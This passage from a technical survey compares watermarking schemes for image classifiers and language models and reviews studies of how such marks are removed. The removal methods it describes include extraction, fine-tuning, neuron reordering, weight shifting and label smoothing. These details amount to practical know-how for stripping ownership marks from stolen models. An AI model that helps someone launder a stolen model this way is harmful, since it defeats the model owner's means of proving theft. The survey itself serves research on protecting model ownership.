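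Real white-box marks change a model's answers slightly, so the argument is not conclusive. Some trace of the message could in principle reach the copy, but the penalties used by Uchida and colleagues and by DeepSigns do nothing to make that happen. The owner would have to tie the message to the answers deliberately, as GradSigns does through the input gradients, and a verifier could then also look for it with queries.

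A thief who already has the weights can remove a mark with far less computation by reordering the neurons than by extracting a copy. Yan and colleagues (2023) note that extraction takes substantial training, usually needs data from the same field, and may reduce accuracy, although newer methods don't need that data. A thief with only query access cannot reorder the neurons and must use extraction, but the copy will not carry a mark that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, even if the thief doesn't know the mark exists.

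## How black-box watermarks are removed, and how well they resist

Unlike most white-box marks, a black-box mark changes some of the model's answers, so an extracted copy could inherit it. But the copy in Jia and colleagues' two-number example lost the mark because the thief queried only ordinary inputs.

### Why triggers are fragile

Shafieinejad and colleagues, like Jia and colleagues, think that a network learns its triggers separately from its main task. They treat triggers as outliers that the network can forget without getting worse at that task.

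Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that a mark can pass into a copy trained on a model's answers to ordinary inputs only through the model's mistakes on those inputs. If the model made no mistakes, its answers would equal the correct labels, and the copy would learn nothing about the mark. To check this, they extracted copies from a marked model at successive stages of its training, and the copies kept less of the mark as the model became more accurate.

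One example is a digit classifier with a logo as the trigger. The triggers make up 10% of the training data and all have the same label, so about a fifth of the examples have that label. A half-trained model also predicts it too often for ordinary digits, and the copy learns this bias. A well-trained model doesn't have the bias, so its copy doesn't learn it.

### The removal experiments of 2019

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the logo and noise triggers, had reason to think extraction impractical. They estimated from an earlier attack on a small network that a thief would need about 100 queries per weight, or 46 million for a ResNet-32 with 0.46 million weights. But Shafieinejad and colleagues copied such a network with 50,000 queries, using only the final labels.

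The experiments used three kinds of trigger: images with a logo, images with a fixed pattern of noise, and abstract images. The training images were split in half between the owner and the thief, which gave the thief 30,000 unlabelled images of handwritten digits and 25,000 from CIFAR-10. The thief labelled these with the marked model and used them to train a new network from scratch. The new network had the same design as the marked model because this should give the watermark its best chance of carrying over.

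They also tested a thief who starts from the stolen weights. The thief first trains the network with a penalty on large weights in every layer. This discourages the overfitting that the network needs to memorise the triggers, so the mark disappears along with some accuracy. The thief then recovers the accuracy by fine-tuning on ordinary pictures, again labelled by the stolen model.

| Task | Triggers | Accuracy lost by extraction | Watermark retention after extraction | Time to train the marked model | Time for extraction | Time with weight access |
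|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logo | 3.7 points | 8.1% | 166 min | 244 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 2.4 points | 3.4% | 178 min | 208 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract pictures | 3.0 points | 20% | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Abstract pictures | 1.2 points | 1% | 203 min | 177 min | 10 min |

On handwritten digits, extraction reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Watermark retention was between 8.5% and 9.6%, about what chance would give with ten classes.

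The CIFAR-10 copy still matched some of the abstract pictures. If there were 100 of them, 20 or more matches would occur by chance about once in 500 tries, which is suspicious but far from the one-in-a-million standard used earlier. If the copy matched 20% of a set of 300, the 60 matches would meet that standard, so the owner could still have identified this copy with a larger trigger set.

On CIFAR-10, extraction took longer than training the marked model, but the thief still saved on labelling, which Shafieinejad and colleagues consider the more expensive part of building a model. With access to the weights, removal was about 5 to 18 times faster than extraction.

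Two features of the experiments favoured the thief. The thief's images came from the same collection as the owner's, a match a real thief would rarely have. On CIFAR-100, Shafieinejad and colleagues also let the thief use the owner's training images, because giving the two sides separate halves of the data lowered accuracy by about 10%. The loss of only 1.2 points depends on this reuse.

In the weight-access attack, the researchers ended the penalty phase when watermark retention had fallen to 10%, which they could measure because they had the triggers. A real thief has no triggers, so can't tell when the mark is gone. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest using their watermark detector for this, but it was right only 74% of the time. The thief could also continue for longer and accept more damage to the model.

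### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested 11 schemes on five image datasets, for a total of 55 watermarked models. The schemes' designers had already tested eight of them against fine-tuning, but only one, the entangled triggers of Jia and colleagues, against model extraction.

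The thief in these tests has the model's weights and half of the test pictures, which the owner did not train on. The thief also uses the stolen model to label pictures from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 model. Lee and colleagues compare a thief who doesn't know the marking scheme with one who does. The informed thief trains a small network to make imitation triggers, which resemble the owner's and make the stolen model give a particular answer. The thief then gives the imitations different labels at random and adds them to the training data, so that the stolen model unlearns the real triggers too.

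The table gives watermark retention on CIFAR-10. The pruning column shows the lowest retention the thief reached while the model lost less than five points of accuracy.

| Scheme | Marked model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, informed | Extraction | Extraction, informed | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 100% | 60% | 54% | 24% | 27% | 100% |
| Logo | 100% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 100% |
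| Noise | 100% | 99.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Unrelated pictures | 100% | 99.1% | 17.3% | 95.3% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Frontier stitching | 100% | 24% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 100% |
| DeepSigns, output layer | 100% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 11% | 100% |
| Entangled triggers | 15.5% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 52.0% | 37.6% | 17.8% |

Pruning barely harms these marks, as their designers had found, but fine-tuning and extraction do more damage. Knowing the scheme helps a thief most when the triggers are noise or unrelated pictures. It helps less with logo triggers, because the imitations of them were poor.

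Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the schemes is ready for use, but that conclusion depends partly on the decision threshold. In their summary, they count a mark as removed when retention falls below 80%. By that standard, fine-tuning by an uninformed thief removed the mark from 36 of the 55 models, and extraction removed it from 26. If the verifier accepts any retention above 10%, the counts fall to 19 and 16.

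With 100 randomly labelled triggers and ten classes, the statistical threshold is 28 matches. The abstract pictures easily passed it after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with 60% or 54% matching. After extraction they fell just short. The informed thief left 27%, one match below the threshold, and at that rate 200 triggers would be enough. A verifier who counts matches against chance is therefore in a better position than the summary suggests, though the logo, frontier-stitching and DeepSigns marks fail even this test after extraction.

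Extraction preserved 95.3% of the triggers made from unrelated pictures, which seems to contradict the argument that triggers do not carry over to the copy. All of these triggers share one label, and a network can learn from them to give that label to pictures outside its task. The thief's queries included pictures from another collection, so the original model's answers probably passed this rule to the copy. The 2019 experiments used only pictures from the task itself, which would not reveal this rule.

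According to Lee and colleagues, watermarks are harder to remove when their triggers lie far from the decision boundary or share one label. A shared label lets the network learn a rule, which is harder to remove than a list of exceptions. They therefore recommend a single label, although it also makes an accidental match on every trigger more likely.

Models were harder to steal when the task had more classes. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, extraction usually lowered accuracy by more than five points, and Lee and colleagues did not count those cases as successes, even though the watermark was often removed. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy on the abstract trigger pictures fell to 2%. These thieves had little suitable data. In the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-100, the thief had 50,000 suitable pictures, and the copy was nearly as good as the original.

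If a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model, the owner can normally win the ownership dispute by producing a copy with only the owner's mark. That copy no longer settles the dispute if the thief has removed the owner's mark. Lee and colleagues tested an attack in which a thief extracts a copy of the model and then marks it with new triggers. In 24 of the 55 models, the thief's mark was clearly stronger than the owner's, by at least 60 percentage points in 21 of them. A registration date for the owner's triggers is little help if too few of them still match.

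### Unmarked networks close to the marked one

Fine-tuning can remove a watermark while changing the network's weights only slightly, which suggests that good networks without the mark lie close to the marked one. In 2023, Gan, Li and colleagues measured this distance in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, treating the weights as one vector and expressing each change as a fraction of its length. Fine-tuning on ordinary images moved the weights by 0.14 of that length, and retention dropped to a low value while accuracy stayed high. A move of 0.03 in the direction that harms the mark most brought retention close to zero.

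A thief can't compute that worst direction without the triggers. The owner can, and Gan and colleagues use it during training. At each step they calculate the small shift δ in the weights θ that weakens the mark most, and then train the network so that the mark still works after the shift:

minimise over θ: L(θ, ordinary data) + α · max over δ of L(θ + δ, triggers), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

L is the ordinary classification loss, α (0.01) sets how much the triggers count, and ε limits the shift to 2% of the weights' length on CIFAR-10. Finding the exact maximum isn't feasible, so the method takes one step of the full permitted length in the direction that increases the trigger loss fastest.

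As a made-up example, suppose the weights have length 100, a trigger gets the owner's label by a margin of 3, and moving the weights by 1 in the worst direction lowers that margin by 2. The permitted shift has length 2, so it can lower the margin by 4, and the network then gives another label. To prevent this, training has to raise the margin above 4 or make it less sensitive to the weights. Either way, a thief has to move the weights further to change the label.

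At first this didn't work, because their network rescales the values in each layer by the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. Triggers have different averages from ordinary pictures, so the owner was strengthening the mark under conditions that did not hold when the thief fine-tuned on ordinary pictures. Gan and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the triggers with the averages of ordinary pictures. With the worst-case shift alone, six removal attacks lowered the retention of a text trigger by 63 points on average, about the same as with normal training. With both changes, the drop was 10 points.

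The thief in these tests has 20% of the original training data. All six attacks start from the stolen weights and repair or retrain them. The table gives the lowest retention after any of the six attacks as well as the average, because a thief needs only one attack that works.

| Task | Triggers | Normal training, average | Normal training, lowest | Hardened training, average | Hardened training, lowest | Accuracy cost of hardening |
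|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Added text | 40% | 17% | 90% | 69% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 14% | 1% | 54% | 3% | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated pictures | 24% | 3% | 94% | 87% | 0.2 points |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Added text | 20% | 4% | 60% | 21% | 2.5 points |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Noise | 10% | 3% | 34% | 1% | 3.0 points |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Unrelated pictures | 49% | 24% | 93% | 82% | 1.1 points |

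Hardening works very well when the watermark's triggers are unrelated pictures and badly when they are noise. With noise, at least one attack, neural network laundering, still removes the watermark almost completely. It reconstructs the trigger pattern from the network and trains the network to ignore it. Unrelated pictures have no common pattern to reconstruct, which Gan and colleagues think is why laundering fails on them.

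Gan and colleagues assume that a thief changes the weights only slightly. They concede that a real thief is limited only by the need to keep the model accurate, and that a watermark must first survive small changes if it is to resist such a thief. Extraction trains a new network that doesn't start near the marked one, so making the watermark survive small weight changes gives no direct protection against it.

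The two studies report very different results for marks that use unrelated pictures on CIFAR-10 with normal training. Fine-tuning left 99% of the mark in Lee and colleagues' tests and 19% in Gan and colleagues' tests. The strength of the fine-tuning probably explains most of the gap. Lee and colleagues made ten passes over the data with a small, fixed learning rate, while Gan and colleagues made 30 passes with a learning rate that started large and then shrank. Gan and colleagues point out that earlier tests had made marks look durable by using very small learning rates. Retention figures after fine-tuning are therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate and the number of passes.

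### Replies to the removal attacks

Both laundering and the informed thief's method build approximate triggers from the stolen network and then make it unlearn them. *Neural Dehydration* (2024) also recovers the mark from the network before erasing it. It needs little data, so an owner can't rely on the thief lacking suitable images.

*SEW* (2026) addresses this kind of attack by making the mark respond only to the exact key. A network marked with an ordinary trigger set also responds to inputs that resemble the triggers, and unlearning these imitations damages its response to the real ones. If the network doesn't respond to imitations, unlearning them should leave the mark intact. A likely drawback is that the real triggers can stop working when a service crops or compresses incoming pictures, because this changes them. Exact matching also doesn't help the mark carry over into an extracted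 copy, since a thief's ordinary queries are even less likely to set off the response.

ComMark takes almost the opposite approach, training its triggers to survive altered inputs. The mark still worked on 98.1% of triggers after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. That is a good result, but it covers only one attack on stolen weights, and the conflicting results for triggers made from unrelated pictures show that stronger fine-tuning can change such a figure considerably. It doesn't measure resistance to extraction or to a thief who reconstructs the triggers.

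Jia and colleagues designed entangled triggers, which are forced through the same units as ordinary pictures, specifically to resist extraction. In tests by Lee and colleagues, extraction left 99.9% of the entangled mark on handwritten digits and 75.8% on traffic signs, compared with 41% and 35% for marks that used abstract pictures. Fine-tuning did much more damage on traffic signs, where retention fell to 27.3%. Entanglement therefore seems to help against extraction on some tasks.

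On harder tasks the entangled mark was weak even before extraction. The owner's TinyImageNet model gave the chosen label for 61% of the triggers, and extraction cut this to 8%. Oddly, the rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 15.5% in the owner's model to 52.0% in the extracted copy. A copy can't inherit more of a mark than the original has, so most of those matches are probably ordinary mistakes, in which the copy misclassifies triggers that resemble the target class. Jia and colleagues subtract the matches that an unmarked network would give, but Lee and colleagues do not.

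### Fine-tuning and merging of language models

Most marks in language models are trigger sets, and *SoK*, a 2025 study of copyright auditing for language models, classes them as watermarks even when their designers call them fingerprints. People who download an open model very often fine-tune it for ordinary purposes, so fine-tuning is the first thing a mark has to survive.

Merging, the other common change, combines two models of the same design, usually by mixing their weights, to get the skills of both without training. If the marked model gets a share α and the other model 1 − α, every weight that carries the mark moves towards its value in the unmarked model. *From Bits to Beliefs* tests this by mixing each marked model with a fine-tuned relative in four ways and varying α from 0.1 to 0.9. A small α weakens both the mark and whatever the thief wanted from the stolen model.

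Several comparisons include two marks, instructional fingerprints and Chain&Hash. Instructional fingerprints train a model to answer strange prompts that ask it to decrypt a message. Chain&Hash uses uncommon questions and picks the reply word with a hash, so that nobody can design a false ownership claim around it. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) each present a new scheme and compare it with both, though *DNF* uses the name HashChain for what appears to be Chain&Hash.

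| Mark | After fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash | Gone in both tests | Quickly erased in *KinGuard* |
| Instructional fingerprints | Unreliable in *KinGuard*, 100% in *DNF* | Quickly erased in *KinGuard*, among the more robust in *DNF* |
| KinGuard's own | Higher than the others | Close to 100% |
| DNF's own | Better with Shakespearean triggers than with code | Better with Shakespearean triggers than with code |

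Chain&Hash clearly did worst, even though it has the better protection against false claims. *KinGuard* and *DNF* contradict each other on instructional fingerprints. Their fine-tuning differs in the same way as in the picture experiments. The *KinGuard* tests used two passes over datasets of up to 52,000 examples, while the *DNF* tests used 5,000 shortened examples from each of two datasets. The base models also differ. The *KinGuard* merging test combined LLaMA2-7B with a model specialised in mathematics, and the *DNF* comparison used Mistral. A mark can evidently look permanent or fragile depending on the test, and each paper's own scheme did well in tests its designers chose.

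*DNF* attributes the survival of some triggers to their rarity. Fine-tuning on everyday text hardly changes the weights that respond to rare tokens or Shakespearean language, so the trigger still produces its reply. Being far from the ordinary data thus helps a trigger survive when a thief keeps the weights. By the outlier argument, it also makes the trigger unlikely to carry over to a copy that a thief trains from scratch.

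*ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it unlearn chosen pieces of information. This resists merging, but further fine-tuning gradually brings back the old answers, weakening the mark. Adding a fact or phrase doesn't cause this drift back towards the model's original knowledge.

A model's size may also affect how well it keeps its mark. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a generator that turns a text prompt into weights carrying a mark. Ten successfully marked versions of each model were fine-tuned for three passes on general instructions or medical conversations. Nearly all the models with 3 and 7 billion weights kept their marks, while those with half a billion were slightly more likely to lose them. The learning rate of 0.00002 is normal for language models, but by the standard of the image experiments this was also a gentle test.

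Strengthening a mark against fine-tuning can make it easier to detect. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses sensible but uncommon replies and reports that they persist after ordinary fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues report that, in experiments with that scheme, a model forgets the replies more easily when training has made it less confident of them. But high confidence is unusual enough for a host to notice and suppress at query time. They argue that an owner who relies on memorised replies can't avoid both problems at once.

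### The 2026 benchmark and the question of distillation

In October 2026, Sentient (2026) announced the Fingerprinting Leaderboard, an open benchmark meant to measure which marks survive copying, fine-tuning, distillation and deliberate attack. The announcement refers to a study in which Sentient's researchers evaded nearly all of ten techniques, including their own. This is apparently the 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues, which also covers ten schemes, including one by some of the same researchers. That study tests the schemes against a hostile host who interferes with queries and answers, so it doesn't show which marks survive fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

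Distilling a language model is the same as extracting it. Experiments on classifiers suggest that the new model will rarely learn the chosen replies to the secret prompts, however firmly the original learned them, because a thief's queries will almost never include those prompts.

A mark in the style of the answers might do better. One of the ten schemes, domain-specific watermarks, trains a model to prefer certain words after certain other words whenever it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health. The owner, who has the secret word lists, calculates how likely an unmarked model would be to use the preferred words so often. Nasery and colleagues found that the mark also appears outside the chosen subject. When they prompted the model with only a common English word, about 35% of the texts carried the mark at a level that unmarked text would reach by chance 1% of the time.

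A thief who has the weights and a second model with the same vocabulary can exploit this leak by estimating some of the word lists from ordinary text and steering the model away from them. The attack made 65% of the test answers unverifiable, while the model kept 92% of its usefulness. The other 35% still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass 1% of the time. Over 100 queries, that is about 35 passes, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. This would be overwhelming evidence if the answers were independent. They are not entirely independent, because they all depend on the same word lists, but the attack clearly left more of the mark intact than its 65% success rate on single queries suggests.

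The same leak could carry the mark into a distilled copy, because the copy learns from ordinary answers, which contain the mark. The owner embeds the mark in a similar way, by training the model to imitate word probabilities that already favour the secret lists. Nasery and colleagues did not test whether a second model picks up the mark from the first, and a thief who mixes in text from other sources would weaken the mark.

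## Both kinds of watermark under the same attacks

Each removal study described so far tested one kind of mark with its own attacks, data and thresholds, so the results don't show which kind is harder to remove. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds together in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* An SoK, or "systematization of knowledge", is a type of survey paper in computer security. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper by Shafieinejad and colleagues.

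### The test bench

The bench covers eight black-box schemes and three white-box ones. Lukas and colleagues sort them into four categories:

- triggers that the owner can make without the model: abstract pictures, unrelated pictures, and pictures with a logo or noise
- triggers that the owner computes from the trained model: frontier stitching, BlackMarks and entangled triggers
- DAWN, which falsifies some of the API's answers
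- marks in the weights or activations: Uchida's scheme, DeepMarks and DeepSigns

The study tested 29 removal attacks of three types. Seven alter each picture before the stolen model processes it, for example by blurring or compressing it. Fifteen change the stolen weights, for example by fine-tuning, pruning or overwriting. The other seven train a new network on the marked model's answers.

The unmarked networks reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet. Thieves who changed the weights had a third of the training images, and the owner had the rest. Thieves who extracted a copy had all the training images, without labels, because extraction needs more data. The extraction results are therefore close to a worst case for the owner.

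An attack succeeded if the copy's match rate fell below the decision threshold and its accuracy dropped by no more than five points.

### Setting the thresholds

Most designers had not explained how to choose a threshold for their scheme, so Lukas and colleagues measured one for each. They generated 100 random keys, each with 100 triggers or bits, and counted the matches on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. They fitted a bell curve to the counts and set the threshold so that an unmarked network would pass 5% of the time.

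For randomly drawn keys, the measured threshold is nearly the same as the one from the binomial formula. With 100 abstract pictures and ten classes, chance gives 10 matches on average with a standard deviation of 3, so the 5% threshold is 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 14.9 matches (14.9%). The measured threshold was 15.0%. For 100 bits in Uchida's scheme, the formula gives 58.2% and the measurement 58.0%.

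The measurement matters more where the formula fails. Frontier stitching uses correct labels, which unmarked networks often give, so its threshold was 53% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. The threshold for noise triggers was 49% on CIFAR-10 but only 2% on ImageNet. The small networks probably put most noisy pictures in one class, which was sometimes the class the owner had chosen.

A 5% false-match rate is far too high for accusing anyone, but in a removal test it favours the owner. Marks that failed at the 15% threshold would also have failed at the one-in-a-million threshold of 28%, and some that passed at 15% might have failed at 28%. The 80% cut-off used by Lee and colleagues favours the thief.

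### Choosing the settings

A scheme can look weak only because the tester chose poor settings for it. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for each scheme and attack and recorded the thief's payoff for every pair. The payoff is the copy's accuracy if the attack removed the mark, and zero if it did not. In this made-up example, each side has two settings:

| Owner's setting | Thief's first setting | Thief's second setting |
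|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (mark survives) | 93 |
| B | 91 | 90 |

The owner expects the thief to pick the best reply. That reply is worth 93 against A and 91 against B, so the owner chooses B.

Lukas and colleagues call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain by switching alone, but their rule does not guarantee one. In the example, an owner who knew that the thief would stick to the first setting would switch to A. The rule in effect lets the thief choose second with full knowledge of what works, which a real thief would not have.

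### The results

None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing the entangled triggers lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any other mark lowered it by at most two.

Extraction was the most effective type of attack overall, and changing the inputs was the least effective. Blurring pictures, or rebuilding them with a small network, removed the abstract-picture and noise marks on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Attacks on the weights removed every mark except the entangled triggers on ImageNet.

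The table shows where three of the attacks removed each mark. Retraining is extraction with a new network that starts from random weights. Transfer learning starts from a public network trained on other images and trains it further on the stolen model's outputs. The third attack, from the 2019 paper, penalises large weights and then fine-tunes.

| Mark | Kind | Retraining | Transfer learning | Penalty, then fine-tuning |
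|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | Black-box | Both datasets | Both | Both |
| Logo | Black-box | Both | Both | CIFAR-10 |
| Noise | Black-box | Both | CIFAR-10 | Neither |
| Unrelated pictures | Black-box | Both | Both | Neither |
| Entangled triggers | Black-box | Neither | Both | CIFAR-10 |
| Frontier stitching | Black-box | CIFAR-10 | Both | CIFAR-10 |
| BlackMarks | Black-box | Both | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
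| DAWN | Black-box | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Uchida | White-box | Both | Both | Neither |
| DeepMarks | White-box | Both | Both | Neither |
| DeepSigns | White-box | Both | Both | Neither |

All three white-box marks disappeared under both kinds of extraction, as expected for a copy with none of the owner's weights. Black-box marks sometimes survived, but no black-box scheme survived every form of extraction.

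Whether extraction removes black-box marks depends heavily on the pictures the thief uses. When the thief used only pictures from Open Images, a collection unrelated to the task, extraction on CIFAR-10 removed the three white-box marks but not the black-box ones. On ImageNet, a thief limited to these pictures could not train an accurate copy.

The entangled triggers of Jia and colleagues survived retraining but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark sits in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. A network trained from scratch has to learn those patterns from the marked model's answers, while transfer learning starts from a public network that has already learned its own.

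DAWN required a special attack called smooth retraining. The thief queries the API with three altered versions of each picture, such as different croppings, and averages the answers, because if one is false, the others are probably right. This removed DAWN's mark on both datasets, even though DAWN is designed to recognise altered copies of a picture.

No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their table shows DAWN surviving it there, and elsewhere they call smooth retraining the only attack that removed DAWN on CIFAR-10. They also list BlackMarks as surviving retraining, but the table shows that retraining removed it. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion that every scheme had a weakness.

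Combining transfer learning with label smoothing removed all eleven marks on both datasets. Label smoothing mixes the stolen model's answer with an equal share for every class. This trains the new network to be less confident in any single answer, which is probably why the remaining marks disappeared. A thief can use this attack without knowing which scheme the owner chose.

### What the attacks cost

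Training an unmarked network took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet on a single Tesla P100, a 2016 graphics processor. Transfer learning took about 40% of that time on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on ImageNet. At a rental price of $0.43 an hour, copying the ImageNet network by transfer learning cost about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch, so computing costs would not deter a thief at this scale.

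Data is a bigger obstacle for the thief. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000 unlabelled pictures and retraining needed 20,000. On ImageNet, both attacks needed about 500,000 suitable pictures.

The time taken by the fastest successful attack depended on the scheme. On CIFAR-10, removing DeepSigns, BlackMarks or the abstract-picture mark took almost no time. On ImageNet, the white-box marks were the fastest to remove. Entangled triggers and unrelated pictures took the longest to remove on both datasets.

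Embedding took at most about 20% of the training time on CIFAR-10 and under 2% on ImageNet. Most marks lowered accuracy by about one point, but damage to one class may barely show in the average. Lukas and colleagues saw networks with logo or entangled triggers stop recognizing a whole class, which lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points when there are 1,000 classes.

### Weight shifting

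The mark of Uchida and colleagues survived every attack on the weights except weight shifting, which Lukas and colleagues designed for white-box marks. It exploits the step in which the verifier averages the filters of a layer. If every filter changed sign, the average and all its projections would change sign too, and every bit would be wrong. Reversing all the filters would ruin the network, so the thief makes a smaller change:

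new filter = old filter − λ₁ × average filter − λ₂ × random noise

If we ignore the noise, subtracting λ₁ times the average from every filter multiplies the average by 1 − λ₁. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues used λ₁ = 1.5, which multiplies the average by −0.5. In the earlier example with four weights, the projections 0.76 and −0.24 become −0.38 and 0.12, so the message changes from 10 to 01.

The network can tolerate having the average filter subtracted because its filters differ and partly cancel in the average. The average is therefore usually much smaller than a typical filter, so subtracting it changes each filter only modestly. Five to ten passes of fine-tuning then recover most of the lost accuracy. The thief does this subtraction in every convolutional layer, so does not need to know which one carries the mark.

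Weight shifting also removed DeepSigns and DeepMarks, which projects the same kind of average. On CIFAR-10 it also removed a few black-box marks, probably because of the fine-tuning.

An owner might respond by looking for the reversed message, since an unrelated model is as unlikely to have nearly every bit wrong as nearly every bit right. But a thief can set λ₁ to 1, which cancels the average completely, so that only the noise and the fine-tuning determine the bits.

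### What the bench leaves out

Lukas and colleagues list undetectability among the requirements for a watermark but test only robustness and integrity, so their results do not show whether black-box marks resist statistical detection better than white-box marks. They test only image classifiers and do not test any of the schemes designed to fix earlier weaknesses, such as RIGA or passports.

The white-box marks may have been weaker than their designers intended. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues put Uchida's mark in a layer of 432 weights, which has fewer filters to average than the layer of 36,864 weights in the original experiments. DeepSigns was unstable on ImageNet with more than one class cluster, and even a simplified version reduced accuracy by more than three points.

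The benchmark by Lukas and colleagues understates how easily a thief can destroy white-box marks by reordering neurons. Only DeepSigns failed under reordering in that benchmark, but when Yan and colleagues reordered every layer in 2022, they also destroyed Uchida's mark. The benchmark probably shuffled only the marked layer's own filters, and Uchida's mark survives that because it averages over them.

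### Why the 2018 comparison favoured DeepSigns

Chen and colleagues had also compared both kinds earlier, testing two white-box and four black-box schemes against fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting. They concluded that DeepSigns, which they had helped to develop, performed best overall.

When the thief overwrote the white-box marks with longer and longer messages, Uchida's mark had bit error rates of 31%, 41%, 51% and 53%, while DeepSigns' mark had no bit errors. Among the black-box marks, only DeepSigns' output-layer mark and the one based on unrelated pictures survived overwriting on every network. Frontier stitching also produced false matches on unmarked networks.

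The 2022 bench's conclusion differs mainly because it included more attacks. The 2018 tests left out neuron reordering, which removed DeepSigns' activation mark almost instantly, and extraction, which removes any of the white-box marks. Chen and colleagues also did not adapt the attacks to each scheme.

The thresholds also differed. Chen and colleagues counted a white-box mark as intact only if every bit was correct. In the first two overwriting tests, 69% and 59% of the bits in Uchida's mark matched, so it would have survived both with a 100-bit message and the 58% threshold of Lukas and colleagues. A verifier who tests against chance would therefore have found a smaller gap between the two schemes.

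### Later comparisons

Later large tests on image classifiers have mostly covered one kind of mark at a time. Yan and colleagues attacked nine white-box schemes in 2023, and *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) tests a removal method on four black-box schemes after extraction. Choi and colleagues compared their own scheme, ChainMarks, with four older ones under 17 attacks, and ChainMarks did best. They set the thresholds for the older schemes by trying random keys on 30 unmarked models. In 2026, *SEW* still describes black-box marks as unable to withstand every attack.

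For language models, the closest equivalent is LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao, Li and colleagues presented in their 2025 *SoK* on copyright auditing. It has 149 model instances built from seven base models, with changes such as fine-tuning, merging, system prompts and retrieved documents. They tested eight methods and scored each by how often it ranked a derived model above an independent one, so guessing would score 0.5. The four white-box methods scored between 0.80 and 0.995, and the four black-box methods between 0.58 and 0.71. At a 1% false-match rate, the best white-box method found 99% of the derived models, and the best black-box method found 36%.

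White-box checking was also fast. Three of the four white-box methods took 50 seconds or less on a set of four models, while the slowest black-box method took about three hours because it had to search for suitable queries.

These results favour white-box checking much more than the 2022 benchmark does, for two reasons. LeaFBench tests natural fingerprints, not embedded marks. It also counts a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the original's parameters. This excludes copies that a thief trains from scratch, in which every white-box mark disappeared.

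*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) also tests embedded marks. Across 48 modified models from six families, the secret prompts of instructional fingerprints and Chain&Hash drew the right reply 52.1% and 58.3% of the time, respectively. Three white-box fingerprints, one of them the paper's own, identified the base model every time. These success rates aren't directly comparable, because picking the right family out of six is easier than getting a particular secret answer.

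Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *SEAL: Subspace-Anchored Watermarks for LLM Ownership* by reading the same watermark with both black-box and white-box access. This SEAL is unrelated to the LoRA scheme of the same name. The owner stores each bit in a separate fact that the model already gets right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Model editing moves the hidden state for "Paris" towards one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1, while keeping the answer "France".

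A verifier with the weights checks which direction the hidden state is closer to. If the verifier has only an API, it looks for small shifts in the scores of a few chosen tokens, so the API has to return those scores. The verifier then uses other questions to correct for later changes to the model.

Dai and colleagues compared their scheme with 11 others on six language models under two kinds of fine-tuning, distillation, merging and reduced numerical precision. Their scheme's average bit error rate was 0.95% with weight access and 1.21% with query access, so the kind of access made little difference for this mark.

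As in 2018, the researchers' scheme did best in their own tests. Most of the 11 competitors were natural fingerprints, and none was an embedded white-box mark. In the distillation test, the thief trains the marked model on a stronger model's answers, so the copy starts from the marked weights. The test does not show whether the mark would transfer to a new model trained on the marked model's answers.

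Dai and colleagues also propose accepting a claim only if every bit matches. If errors at the average rates were spread evenly, a 64-bit message would be recovered without error only about half the time. They suggest error-correcting codes, but a threshold that allows a few wrong bits would also solve the problem and add almost no false matches.
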